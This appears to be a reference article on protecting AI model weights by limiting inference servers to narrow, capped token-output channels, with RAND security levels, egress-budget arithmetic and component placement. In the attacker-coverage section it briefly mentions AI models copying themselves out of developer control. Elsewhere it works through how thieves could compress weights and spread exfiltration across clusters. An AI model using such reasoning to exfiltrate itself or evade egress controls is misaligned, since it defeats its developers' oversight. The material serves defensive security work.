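# Inference servers restricted to narrow token-output interfaces

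## Model weights, inference servers and the case for a narrow output

An inference server is a computer that runs a trained AI model to answer requests. The largest language models take up terabytes of memory on these servers, while the text they produce takes up very little. The narrow-output design uses this difference to make models harder to steal. Operators close every way out of the machines that hold the model except one slow, strictly defined channel for generated text. Someone who breaks into such a machine can still read the model, but needs weeks or months to send a copy out over the network.

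### Weights and their size

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. To run the model, a program combines them with numbers that represent the input text through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the result determines the next piece of the answer. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target a model's weights. Training reportedly cost 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, each about four characters of English). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may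 be able to infer it from the weights themselves. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (learned values) times the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use two bytes per parameter, and many reduce that to one byte or half a byte for serving, at some loss of precision. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, has 671 billion parameters (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026), so it fills about 1.3 TB at two bytes each. In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily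 Online, 2026) ranks it as the largest open model in the world. Its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*) lists 2.8 trillion parameters in an 8-bit (one-byte) format, so it fills roughly 2.8 TB. At half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 TB.

### From prompt to answer

In the first phase of inference, prefill, the model processes the prompt and stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a working memory called the KV cache. In the second phase, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. At each step it uses the cache and adds an entry for the new token, so it does not have to reprocess the whole text.

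A weight host is a machine that holds the weights in memory to run the model. A large model is usually spread over several accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and often over several hosts. These hosts exchange a great deal of data in both phases, but the user needs only the answer.

A hypothetical cluster of ten hosts, each with eight accelerators, runs a 1 TB model and generates 20,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes a token, its output is 80 kB a second, or 6.9 GB a day. A 100-gigabit network link, like the one between the two machines in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments, could carry the full 1 TB of weights in 80 seconds. At 80 kB a second, the same transfer would take 145 days.

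The weight boundary is the line around all weight hosts, across which operators restrict traffic. Data that leaves it is egress. Incoming traffic matters much less for theft. The weights have to come in when a host starts up, and a limit on egress doesn't slow that down.

### The argument in four premises

1. Weights are large. RAND made this one of its technical assumptions and expected frontier models, the most capable of their day, to grow substantially. It also named the condition under which the approach stops working: much smaller models that are dangerous enough to be worth stealing. Growth is not automatic either, since Moonshot AI's previous flagship, *Kimi K3*, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3.1 Pro. *How much text a model sends out compared with the size of its weights* takes up this premise.

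2. Legitimate output is small. The output budget is the number of bytes that legitimate service needs to send out in a given time. What counts is its ratio to the size of the weights, so a popular model can fail here even if every single answer is short. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, make the ratio an explicit condition: where models are not substantially larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, operators need other controls. The same section tests this premise for whole services, and *How many bits each kind of response needs* tests it for single answers.

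3. Operators can confine the output to one channel. Generated text is far from the only thing that normally leaves a server. Machines also send logs and crash reports, administrators log in from elsewhere, and hosts pass data to other hosts. All of this must either stay inside the boundary or go through the same narrow opening, where a gateway (a machine at the boundary that parses each response and writes a new one for the outside) lets only text of the expected form through. Five sections deal with the difficulties: those on which machines need the weights, on fast links, on gateways, on logs, and on crash dumps and administrative access.

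4. Something that the attacker does not control can cap the channel. An output cap is an enforced upper limit on the rate of egress. If the program that enforces it runs on the weight host, an attacker who has taken over the host can switch it off, so the cap has to sit elsewhere. *Where the output cap is enforced* covers the options. Even a sound cap leaves the attacker some room underneath it, and two further checks aim to shrink that room: byte accounting, which compares the bytes that left with the bytes that the generated tokens explain, and inference verification, which re-runs logged responses on a trusted machine to see whether the model would have produced them. Each has a section of its own.

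If all four premises hold, an attacker who needs *S* bytes and faces a cap of *C* bytes a second needs at least *S*/*C* seconds. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack.

RAND advised defenders to set *S* to at most a tenth of the model's full file size. Copies with only 4 bits per parameter still perform decently. Many models are also mixtures of experts, in which only some parts work on any given token, and a quarter of such a model might already be dangerous if stolen. The times below are for the example cluster, with a cap exactly at its output budget of 80 kB a second.

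| Data the attacker needs | Using the whole channel | Using a tenth of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (all the weights) | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100 GB (a tenth of them) | 14.5 days | 145 days |

An attacker who uses the whole channel leaves no capacity for customers, who would notice at once. The right-hand column is therefore more realistic for a thief who wants to stay hidden.

The cluster's figures are modest, though. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated that a rack of 72 current accelerators serving DeepSeek-R1 might need 1.4 MB a second of output bandwidth, assuming up to about 10,000 tokens a second per accelerator and two bytes a token. At that rate, the model's 1.3 TB of weights could be copied out in about 11 days, and a tenth of them in little more than one. This is an upper estimate of throughput, but it shows that the second premise may hold by only a small margin on fast hardware.

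### Which attackers the design covers

The design assumes that other defences have failed and that an attacker, either an outside intruder or an employee with legitimate access, already controls a weight host. RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, and warned that strength against one kind of attack does not protect against the others. A cap on egress is attractive because it does not depend on how the attacker got in.

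The attacker may also be the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's control as a distinct form of insider threat, and note that defences against them overlap heavily with defences against hostile states. A model that gained control of the weight host it runs on would face the same division as a human thief.

Several kinds of loss fall outside the design:

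- Physical theft. A person who carries a storage drive out of the building bypasses the network altogether.
- Copies of the weights elsewhere. A second copy on a research machine with an ordinary network connection makes the cap around the inference servers pointless, and RAND names less secure copies as a route to theft even where everything else is in order.
- Imitation. Anyone who can put many questions to a model can train another model on the answers (the technical term is distillation). These answers are legitimate output, so a cap limits their number at most.
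- Small secrets. The architecture of a model fits in an engineer's head. A separate RAND report points out that algorithmic insights, the know-how behind better training, can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

An attacker who controls a weight host can also use the model there until someone notices. This is a smaller loss than a stolen copy of the weights, because it ends when the operators regain control.

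### The five security levels

The 2024 RAND report contains the best-known proposal for limiting output to protect weights. It draws partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What the benchmark asks for around the weights |
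|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and indiscriminate attacks | Access control and basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with oversight of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Simple, hardened interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A hardware limit on total output |
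| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

The narrow interface first appears at SL3. From that level up, even authorised staff may no longer read the weights directly, and every interface to them must satisfy at least one approved constraint. RAND suggested three. Under the first, the security team certifies a small set of functions as hard to abuse. For ordinary inference, such a function takes in text and returns only the generated tokens or the logits, which are the model's scores for possible next tokens. RAND stressed that certification must account for repeated requests, because a function that reveals one weight per call is harmless if called once but could expose the whole model if called without limit.

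The second constraint lets researchers run any code on the weights but allows less output, with the environment's total kept below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. RAND's example numbers do not quite fit together, because it also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher and a ceiling of 50 accounts. If all 50 accounts used their quota, 600 GB a year would leave, or 60 percent of a 1 TB model. If those accounts colluded or were compromised, they could take out the cautious "effective" tenth of the weights in two months. The aggregate limit protects the weights, and personal quotas help only if they add up to less than that limit.

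The third constraint is an isolated network. Engineers work freely on machines with no outside connection, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND thought this promising for the most flexible work but expensive and hard to scale.

At SL4 the limit covers every connection. A device or data centre that holds the weights may send out no more than a fixed share of their size each year, for example 5 percent, and hardware must enforce the limit, such as a cable that cannot carry more. All interfaces to the outside must also run on simple, specialised chips that cannot execute arbitrary code. For a 1 TB model, a 5 percent limit allows 50 GB a year, which the example cluster, at 6.9 GB a day, would reach in a little over a week. RAND called for more research on where to set the threshold.

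### The dispute among the experts

Limits on output were among the points the experts disagreed about most. RAND reports a "heated debate" over how well they work and how much they harm legitimate use. Some experts considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they don't work and can't be imposed without severely harming it. The experts broadly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but agreed less towards SL4 and SL5, where opinions ranged from thinking that SL3 measures already suffice against everyone to thinking that nothing seriously hinders a top-priority state operation.

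Both camps may be right about cost, but for different services. The SL4 example allows 50 GB of output a year, or about 34 million tokens a day. That would give each of 500 employees about 68,000 tokens a day, far more than most people read, but it covers only 2 percent of what the example cluster generates for the public. A company that knows its own traffic can work out which case applies. Effectiveness is harder to settle because it depends on whether every other way out of the server is closed, and a single forgotten connection can bypass the limit.

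In February 2024, a few months before the final RAND report, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping total uploads from inference servers to protect weights even after a complete compromise. In 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary egress bandwidth controls alongside its model Claude Opus 4. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposed inference verification and recommended combining it with egress limits. The *SL5 Standard* of March 2026 specified a physical bandwidth limit around Weight Enclaves, its term for the isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models. A month later, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggested compressing answers so heavily that operators could set even lower caps for their most capable models.

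## How much text a model sends out compared with the size of its weights

An output cap delays a thief only if customers need much less data than the thief needs to steal the weights. This is true by a wide margin for a single cluster, but no longer for the total output of a large AI company. Much of the disagreement about the design comes from some people considering a single cluster and others a whole company.

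### Budget, capacity and cap

The operator can set the output cap anywhere between the output budget, which is the number of bytes that legitimate service needs to send out, and link capacity, which is the most that the cables and network cards can carry. Customer demand determines the budget, and the equipment the operator bought determines link capacity. If the cap is below the budget, the operator can't serve all legitimate demand, and a cap equal to link capacity adds no restriction.

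The example cluster's budget is 80 kB a second, and a 100-gigabit link can carry about 156,000 times as much. Without a cap, an intruder could use all of the link's spare capacity.

Published figures rarely give the egress budget directly. Companies usually report tokens processed, which include customers' prompts, and those are not sent out. The number of tokens generated is a closer measure, but it can still overstate the budget because many models write long passages of reasoning before the answer, and the operator can keep these inside the boundary.

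Demand also varies over the day, so a cap has to allow for the busiest hour. Suppose the cluster sends out an average of 80 kB a second and the operator sets the cap at twice that. On average half the channel is then unused, and an attacker who fills only the unused part can get 6.9 GB out a day without delaying any answers. An additional limit on the daily total helps because the operator can allow bursts and still hold the day's volume close to what customers need.

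### How long a theft takes

The full formula for the length of a theft includes the attacker's share of the output:

*time to send the weights = weight size / (egress rate × share the attacker controls)*

In the example cluster, sending out the weights would take 145 days if the attacker controlled every outgoing byte, and four years if they controlled only a tenth. That share is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on how many responses the attacker can tamper with and how much hidden data each one can carry before it stops looking like a normal answer.

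*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives rough estimates of both sizes. It assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, about 30 kB, for a total of 3 TB a day. An attacker runs up to 200,000 of the accounts, since more would stand out, and can use a tenth of the bits those accounts receive. That gives the attacker 600 MB a day, or 0.02 percent of the traffic. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 3.6 TB, so stealing it would take 6,000 days.

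The paper also accounts for compression, which the simple formula leaves out. A thief can shrink the weights before sending them and retrain them somewhat afterwards. Shrinking them 32-fold cuts the transfer from 6,000 days to 188. With a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, the chance of finishing unnoticed rises from about one in 400 to more than four in five. The experiments support 16-fold compression with little loss on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The higher figures, up to 100-fold and beyond, depend on larger models that were not fully tested.

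All of these inputs are guesses. The detection rate is the least certain, because it is assumed to stay the same however much the attacker does (Brown and colleagues list this among their limitations). The share of usable bits could also be far below a tenth if the operator re-runs responses to check them. It can't reach zero, though. An inference server must return tokens to its clients, so an operator can monitor and slow that channel but not close it (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*).

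### A thousand clusters

A large provider runs many copies of the same model. A thousand clusters like the one in the example would together generate 20 million tokens a second and send out 6.9 TB a day, about seven times the size of the weights. Someone who controlled all of that output could use it to send out the whole model in three and a half hours.

How much this matters depends on how much access the attacker has gained. The table gives the time to send 1 TB when each cluster has its own cap of 80 kB a second.

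| Clusters the attacker controls | Using all their output | Using a tenth | Using a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10 | 14.5 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 1.4 days | 14.5 days | 145 days |
| 1,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.4 days | 14.5 days |

Adding clusters does not change the top row. An operator who adds another thousand doubles the fleet's output, but a thief confined to one cluster still needs 145 days. Faster hardware would shorten that time. The rack that Sarbakysh and Moskvin considered, at up to 1.4 MB a second, would send out 1 TB in about eight days.

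The bottom row is the worrying one because operators normally install the same software on every cluster and manage them all with the same tools, so a flaw or stolen password that opens one cluster may well open the rest. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* calls this fast exfiltration, in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights and the theft is over before anyone can step in. A cap on the fleet's total output doesn't help, since it would have to let through the 6.9 TB a day that customers need. Besides limiting output, the operator has to keep break-ins from spreading between clusters.

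The same paper distinguishes fast theft from two slower kinds. If a leak takes days or weeks, the operator's security staff have a chance to notice and intervene. If it takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the theft is complete. So 145 days is a comfortable margin if the security team investigates alarms within a week, but a poor one if nobody is monitoring and the model will stay valuable for two years.

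### Greenblatt's volume argument

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt hoped that upload limits could do more than delay the theft of a model's weights. In the most ambitious version of the proposal, the operator caps the total data a model sends out over its lifetime below the size of its weights, which is possible if the model sends out less than that. Even an attacker who controlled every inference server could then never get a full copy out over the network.

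Whether lifetime output can be that small depends partly on how much developers spend on training. A developer whose best model handles vastly more tokens in use than it saw in training has probably underspent on training, because a better model would have been worth the money. Greenblatt therefore expected lifetime tokens to exceed training tokens by at most a factor of ten or a hundred, and perhaps to fall below them. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for getting the most capable model from a fixed amount of training computation, a developer uses about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Most of the tokens a model handles in use are prompt tokens, which never need to leave the server.

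Suppose lifetime tokens equal training tokens and the model writes one token for every nine it reads. It then generates two tokens, or 8 bytes of text, per parameter. Each parameter takes up one or two bytes, so lifetime output is four to eight times the size of the weights. At the upper end of Greenblatt's range, it is several hundred times their size. The post predicted that total output would exceed the size of the model by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and relied on heavy compression of the responses to make up the difference.

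Greenblatt made the claim only for a company's most capable model. Developers train cheaper models to serve large numbers of people, and these models generate far more tokens than they have parameters. Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, then OpenAI's inexpensive model, as an example.

Greenblatt's second calculation compared the output of a very large model with the size of its weights. It assumed that GPT-4 takes up about 1 TB when compressed and that each generation is ten times larger, which put a future GPT-6 at 100 TB. If that model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt called optimistic, the books would fill 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. This result depends almost entirely on the compression, since the same books stored as plain text at 4 bytes per token would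 fill 3,200 TB, or 32 times the size of the weights.

In the post, Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could, fairly cheaply, make it impossible for attackers to get the weights without defeating the data centre's physical security. He put the chance that serious work on compression and upload limits would provide a useful defence, though without strong guarantees, at about 60 percent.

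Redwood Research argued that an attacker would struggle to use much of a model's output to smuggle out the weights, even where total output is several times their size. Huge numbers of fake customers are hard to hide over a long period, and real customers read their answers and would notice if the quality dropped. An attacker may therefore have to tamper with a large fraction of all traffic for a long time without being noticed. This more modest argument does not depend on Chinchilla scaling or on any forecast of how large models will become.

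Greenblatt later became less confident in the plan as a whole. OpenAI had begun to release small models that spent more computation on each question, and from the speed of one of them, o1-mini, Greenblatt guessed with very low confidence that it had around 100 billion parameters. At one byte each, that is 100 GB, which the example cluster could send out in two weeks. Long reasoning made small models more attractive to build, but it also reduced the share of generated text that had to be sent out, since users don't normally need to see the reasoning.

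### The objection from volume

Roy Rinberg and co-authors begin with the customers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* they observe that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. No cap can go below what the service needs, so at that volume a cap alone buys little time. Their worked case is a 1 TB model and 1 TB of traffic a day, where an attacker needs about one day. With inference verification on top, they estimate more than 200 days. (The paper prints the traffic as "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits, but only gigabytes give the one-day result.)

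In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words per day and that all people on earth generated about 100 trillion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Generating About 100 Billion Words Per Day*. Rinberg and co-authors used this statement for a sense of scale, converting OpenAI's 100 billion words into about 200 GB of text.

That figure looks too low because it allows only 2 bytes a word. An English word has about five letters plus a space, so 100 billion words fill roughly 600 GB. Counting in tokens gives a similar total of 530 GB, at 1.33 tokens a word and 4 bytes a token. Even if the servers sent each token as a 2-byte number instead of text, the total would be around 270 GB.

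A later estimate contains a larger error in the same direction. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimate OpenAI's output at 1 TB a day, again compared with a 1 TB model. They started from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, which handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At their 2 bytes a token that is 2 TB, but their footnote gives 500 GB. They then assume that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, which brings the corrected figure to 4 TB a day, or 8 TB at 4 bytes a token. A theft at full speed would then take between three and six hours, rather than the one day they estimated.

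These corrections strengthen the objection, but they don't address the most natural reply, that no single site carries all the traffic. A reader of the compression post estimated how much each of Google's data centres sends out. Google reported processing about a quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If a tenth were output, at 2 bytes each, and ten data centres shared the load, each would send out about 700 GB a day. Allowing for growth since then, the reader suggested 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, roughly the size of the weights, which were also put at 1 to 10 TB.

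Splitting the traffic ten ways isn't enough on these numbers. But an operator could draw the weight boundary around each cluster instead of the whole data centre, with a separate cap and gateway for each. This would achieve the result in the top row of the table above, but the operator would have to build and maintain a thousand boundaries. Whether that is practical depends on how much the clusters need to exchange with one another.

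### Output and model size in 2026

By 2026, output volumes were well above those in this debate. Altman said in December 2025 that an AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day (Thompson, 2026, *Output per frontier AI model*). Thompson estimates that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the largest producer at the end of 2025, with its Doubao models generating 15.75 trillion output tokens a day.

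Google publishes only the number of tokens it processes. In May 2026 it reported 3.2 quadrillion a month, or about 107 trillion a day. Part of this traffic comes from outside customers who call the models directly from their own software. These customers used more than 16 billion tokens a minute according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that this figure had reached nearly 32 billion a minute by late October.

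Calculating generated tokens from processed tokens requires a guess about the share that is output. Thompson assumes a quarter and notes that coding and agent work (where a model carries out long tasks with little supervision) has a higher share of input. The reader who worked out Google's traffic assumed a tenth, based on OpenRouter's numbers. OpenRouter's traffic is unusually well documented because *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 100 trillion tokens of it, but its customers may not resemble Google's. The table uses both fractions for Google and 4 bytes per token throughout.

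| Source of the text | Tokens generated a day | Text a day | Compared with a 6 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company, December 2025 (Altman) | about 10 trillion | 40 TB | 7 times |
| ByteDance's Doubao, end of 2025 | 15.75 trillion | 63 TB | 10 times |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 11 to 27 trillion | 43 to 107 TB | 7 to 18 times |
| Google, direct customer use only, October 2026 | 5 to 12 trillion | 18 to 46 TB | 3 to 8 times |

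The 6 TB in the last column assumes a very large current model at one byte per parameter. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates 6 trillion parameters for a model the size of Anthropic's Fable. In the comments on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, the same reader cites Elon Musk for 3 trillion parameters in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and 6 trillion in Grok 5. The reader also cites an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 that mentions "multi-terabyte model weights". Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion, is one of the few models whose size anyone can check. The largest models have therefore grown, and Greenblatt's worry about shrinking models now applies mainly to the cheaper ones companies sell alongside them.

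Text output has grown much faster than model weights. In early 2024 OpenAI's 100 billion words a day came to about 0.5 TB. If GPT-4 had the 1.8 trillion parameters that Brown and colleagues assumed, that daily output was less than a third the size of the model's weights, at one byte per parameter. At 10 trillion tokens a day and 6 trillion parameters, which is about 75 times the text and three times the weights, daily output would be nearly seven times the size of the weights.

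The same figures allow a rough check on Greenblatt's argument. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model with 6 trillion parameters would train on 120 trillion tokens. A company generating 10 trillion tokens a day would pass that in 12 days and reach 1,800 trillion, or 15 times the training tokens, in six months. That ratio is within the range Greenblatt allowed, so the economic reasoning has held up reasonably well. The hope that total output might stay below the size of the weights has not held up, because six months of output would fill more than 20 TB even at 0.1 bits per token. In 80 days, the company would generate enough text for a book for every person on earth, which was Greenblatt's example of an obviously massive amount.

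These totals overstate the problem for any one model because they cover everything a company serves, including small models whose theft would matter less, and count reasoning tokens that never leave the data center. Still, a flagship model that produced a tenth of 10 trillion daily tokens would send out text equal to two thirds of the size of its weights every day. The cap for a widely used public model therefore has to apply to each cluster separately.

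### Models that few people use

The ratio is very different for a model that a company uses mostly internally. The *SL5 Standard*, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an AI company close to automating its own research, whose best model is more valuable for internal work than for serving customers, and a network with no outside connections. Its condition that the model be substantially larger than its output is easier to meet in this setting. The operator then sets the bandwidth limit based on the model's size and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the model would take unacceptably long.

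Internal use can also be large. Thompson lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 20 billion a day, more than any person could read or write. If a tenth of those tokens were output, they came to 8 GB of text a day, more than the output of the whole example cluster.

The standard addresses this by keeping most of the traffic from crossing the boundary. Operators can place systems that need a lot of data next to the model, or send out summaries instead of raw results. They can also have the strong model write only the high-level plan for an experiment and have weaker models outside the boundary carry it out. Redwood Research suggested something similar for staff who use a model heavily. They would work with its output in a neighbouring data centre, which would have its own limit on what could be sent further.

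Suppose an operator wants the theft of a 6 TB model to take at least a year, even if the attacker has the whole channel and needs only a tenth of the weights, as RAND advised assuming. The time formula then gives a cap of 600 GB a year, or 1.6 GB a day. That is about 410 million tokens, a fifth of what the OpenAI employee's work would have generated.

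## Which machines need to hold the weights

To give each cluster its own cap, the operator has to know exactly which machines the cap covers. For most components, this depends on whether they need to read the weights to do their job. Those that do belong inside the weight boundary. The rest normally belong outside, because every extra program inside gives an attacker another way in and usually brings its own traffic, which the boundary then has to let through.

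Some machines that don't need the weights can still read them. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in accelerator memory, lists several parties that may be able to reach a running model's weights while taking no part in inference. They include other customers' virtual machines on shared hardware, accelerators on the same internal network doing other work, and anyone who taps the physical connections between chips. The operator can either remove such access or treat the machine as inside the boundary and restrict it accordingly.

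The machines that hold the weights also include the file servers from which hosts load the model and the systems that store backups. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. In an AI security guide, RAND tells developers to store the weights on secure servers instead.

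A machine that holds only part of the model still belongs inside the security boundary. If the example cluster spreads its 1 TB model evenly over ten hosts, each host has 100 GB and none can run the model alone, but an attacker who reaches all ten can put the pieces together.

### An AI service, component by component

| Component | What it does | Side of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancer | Spreads requests over clusters | Outside |
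| Tokenizer | Turns text into token numbers and back | Outside |
| Scheduler | Decides when and where each request runs | Part outside, part inside |
| Accelerator hosts | Run the model | Inside |
| Safety classifiers | Flag harmful prompts and answers | Outside if they read only text |
| Retrieval | Finds documents for the model to use | Outside |
| Tool and code execution | Carries out actions the model requests | Outside |
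| Conversation store | Keeps earlier messages | Outside, except for hidden reasoning |
| Billing | Charges customers for tokens | Outside |

The accelerator hosts clearly need to hold the weights, since they use them at every step of prefill and decode. A load balancer needs only data on which clusters are available and how busy they are.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, assigns load balancing, token counting, rate limits and content filtering to a single "AI gateway" between customers and the model. This gateway does more than the one in the narrow-output design, but none of its tasks requires the weights.

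A billing machine outside the host can count the tokens that reach the customer, but not the reasoning tokens that stay inside, which customers often pay for too. The host therefore has to report the number of reasoning tokens. A count of up to a million fits in 20 bits, so the gateway can accept only a short number in that field.

The tokenizer needs a fixed list of vocabulary entries. If the operator places the tokenizer outside, the hosts send out only token numbers, and the gateway can check that each number is on the list before turning it into text.

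A scheduler can choose a cluster for each request from outside the weight host. It also has to choose, many times a second, which requests share the next step of computation, so operators normally run that part on the weight host even though it never reads the weights. The outside part needs only a few numbers from inside every second, such as the length of the queue.

Safety classifiers that read text are usually separate, smaller models with their own weights. They can run outside the restricted server, screening prompts before they enter and answers after they leave. If a classifier also has to read the model's hidden reasoning, the operator should run it inside the server, because otherwise all of that reasoning would have to leave.

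Retrieval systems search a database of documents and add what they find to the prompt. According to Guo and Tomlinson, these databases are usually on a company's own IT systems or in the cloud. This suits an inference server with a narrow output, because the server sends out a short search query and receives the documents, which may be long.

Tool and code execution has the strongest case for staying outside the boundary. An agent's sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) executes code that the model has just written, perhaps after reading a malicious web page. This code often needs to download other software from the internet. A sandbox inside the boundary would put untrusted programs next to the weights and require a second outbound connection besides the token interface.

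### One agent request, turn by turn

Suppose a customer asks an agent on the example cluster to repair a program that fails its tests. The request, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions total 6,000 incoming tokens, or 24 kB at 4 bytes a token. The model then works through five turns. These figures are illustrative.

| Turn | Reasoning kept inside | What goes out | What comes back |
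|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 tokens | A code search: 50 tokens, 200 bytes | Search results: 8 kB |
| 2 | 400 tokens | A request to open a file: 50 tokens, 200 bytes | The file: 32 kB |
| 3 | 1,500 tokens | Corrected lines: 700 tokens, 2.8 kB | A confirmation: 200 bytes |
| 4 | 100 tokens | A command to run the tests: 50 tokens, 200 bytes | The test log: 12 kB |
| 5 | 400 tokens | The final answer: 250 tokens, 1 kB | Nothing |

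In total, 4.4 kB leaves the boundary and about 76 kB enters, not counting the formatting around each message. If the outside software has to resend the whole conversation on every turn, as many services require, incoming traffic rises to about 270 kB and outgoing traffic stays the same.

The model generated 4,100 tokens for this task, and only 1,100 of them had to leave the cluster. At 20,000 tokens a second, the cluster could handle nearly five such tasks every second and send out about 21 kB a second, roughly a quarter of its 80 kB per-second budget.

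This saving depends on where the reasoning is stored between turns. The model may need its earlier reasoning to continue, and if the conversation store is outside the boundary, the hosts have to send the reasoning out and receive it again with the next request. Egress then rises to as much as 16.4 kB. Encrypting the reasoning protects it from customers but makes the defender's job harder, because a gateway can't tell whether an encrypted block contains reasoning or something else. The operator can avoid both problems by keeping a small store for reasoning inside the boundary. The store doesn't need the weights, so the original test would put it outside, but the traffic it saves justifies an exception.

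Tool design also affects how much the model must output. In the third turn, the model sent only the lines it had changed. If the tool required the complete 8,000-token file, that turn would send out 32 kB and the whole task 33.6 kB, nearly eight times as much. Tools that accept small edits, or let the model name a file instead of repeating its contents, keep the output budget low without making the agent less capable.

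### Cases that strain the test

Some safety classifiers read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. These classifiers can be tiny and don't need the weights. But one that reads 8,000 two-byte activations per generated token takes in 16 kB per token, which for the example cluster is 320 MB a second, or 4,000 times the output budget. It therefore has to run behind the narrow interface and send out only its verdict, which can be a single byte.

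Draft models pose a similar problem. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. Theft of the small model's weights may matter little, so an operator might want to run it outside the weight hosts. Its guesses would not count against the output budget, because they are input to those hosts. But to continue, the small model has to know which guesses the large model accepted, including those in the reasoning. In the agent example, this would bring egress back up to 16.4 kB, and the large model would wait for a network round trip every few tokens. Some drafting methods also read the large model's activations or reuse some of its layers. The draft model therefore normally belongs on the weight hosts.

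Inference can in principle be split over longer distances. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system that divides it between machines over a wide-area network. If the model were secret, the weight boundary would have to include every machine that runs some of its layers.

Customer fine-tunes are versions of a model that customers have adapted with further training on their own examples. A fully retrained copy of the example model is another 1 TB of weights and clearly belongs inside. Many services instead train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the original model when it runs. It is safer to keep adapters inside too and let customers use them only through the ordinary text service. Customers may feel entitled to download their adapters, which are useless without the original model, but downloading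 a 1 GB adapter would use the example cluster's whole output budget for three and a half hours. The gateway also can't check a large file of numbers with no obvious meaning the way it checks text.

Some fine-tuning also uses a customer's own program to grade the model's answers during training. That program is untrusted code and has to run outside the boundary, so every answer it grades must be sent out. A million answers of 500 tokens each come to 2 GB, or about seven hours of the cluster's output budget. The operator can reduce this traffic by offering a fixed set of grading programs that run inside.

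Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, is the hardest case because it needs both the weights and freedom to experiment. A researcher may want to record activations for a billion tokens, which at 16 kB a token makes 16 TB. That is sixteen times the size of the model and too much to send out. Researchers also write new code constantly, and each new program run next to the weights is a risk. One compromise is to develop methods on a less sensitive model outside, run a reviewed version on the protected model inside, and send out only charts and summary figures. This works well for measurements planned in advance, but it slows exploratory work, where the result of one experiment determines the next.

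### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 Standard

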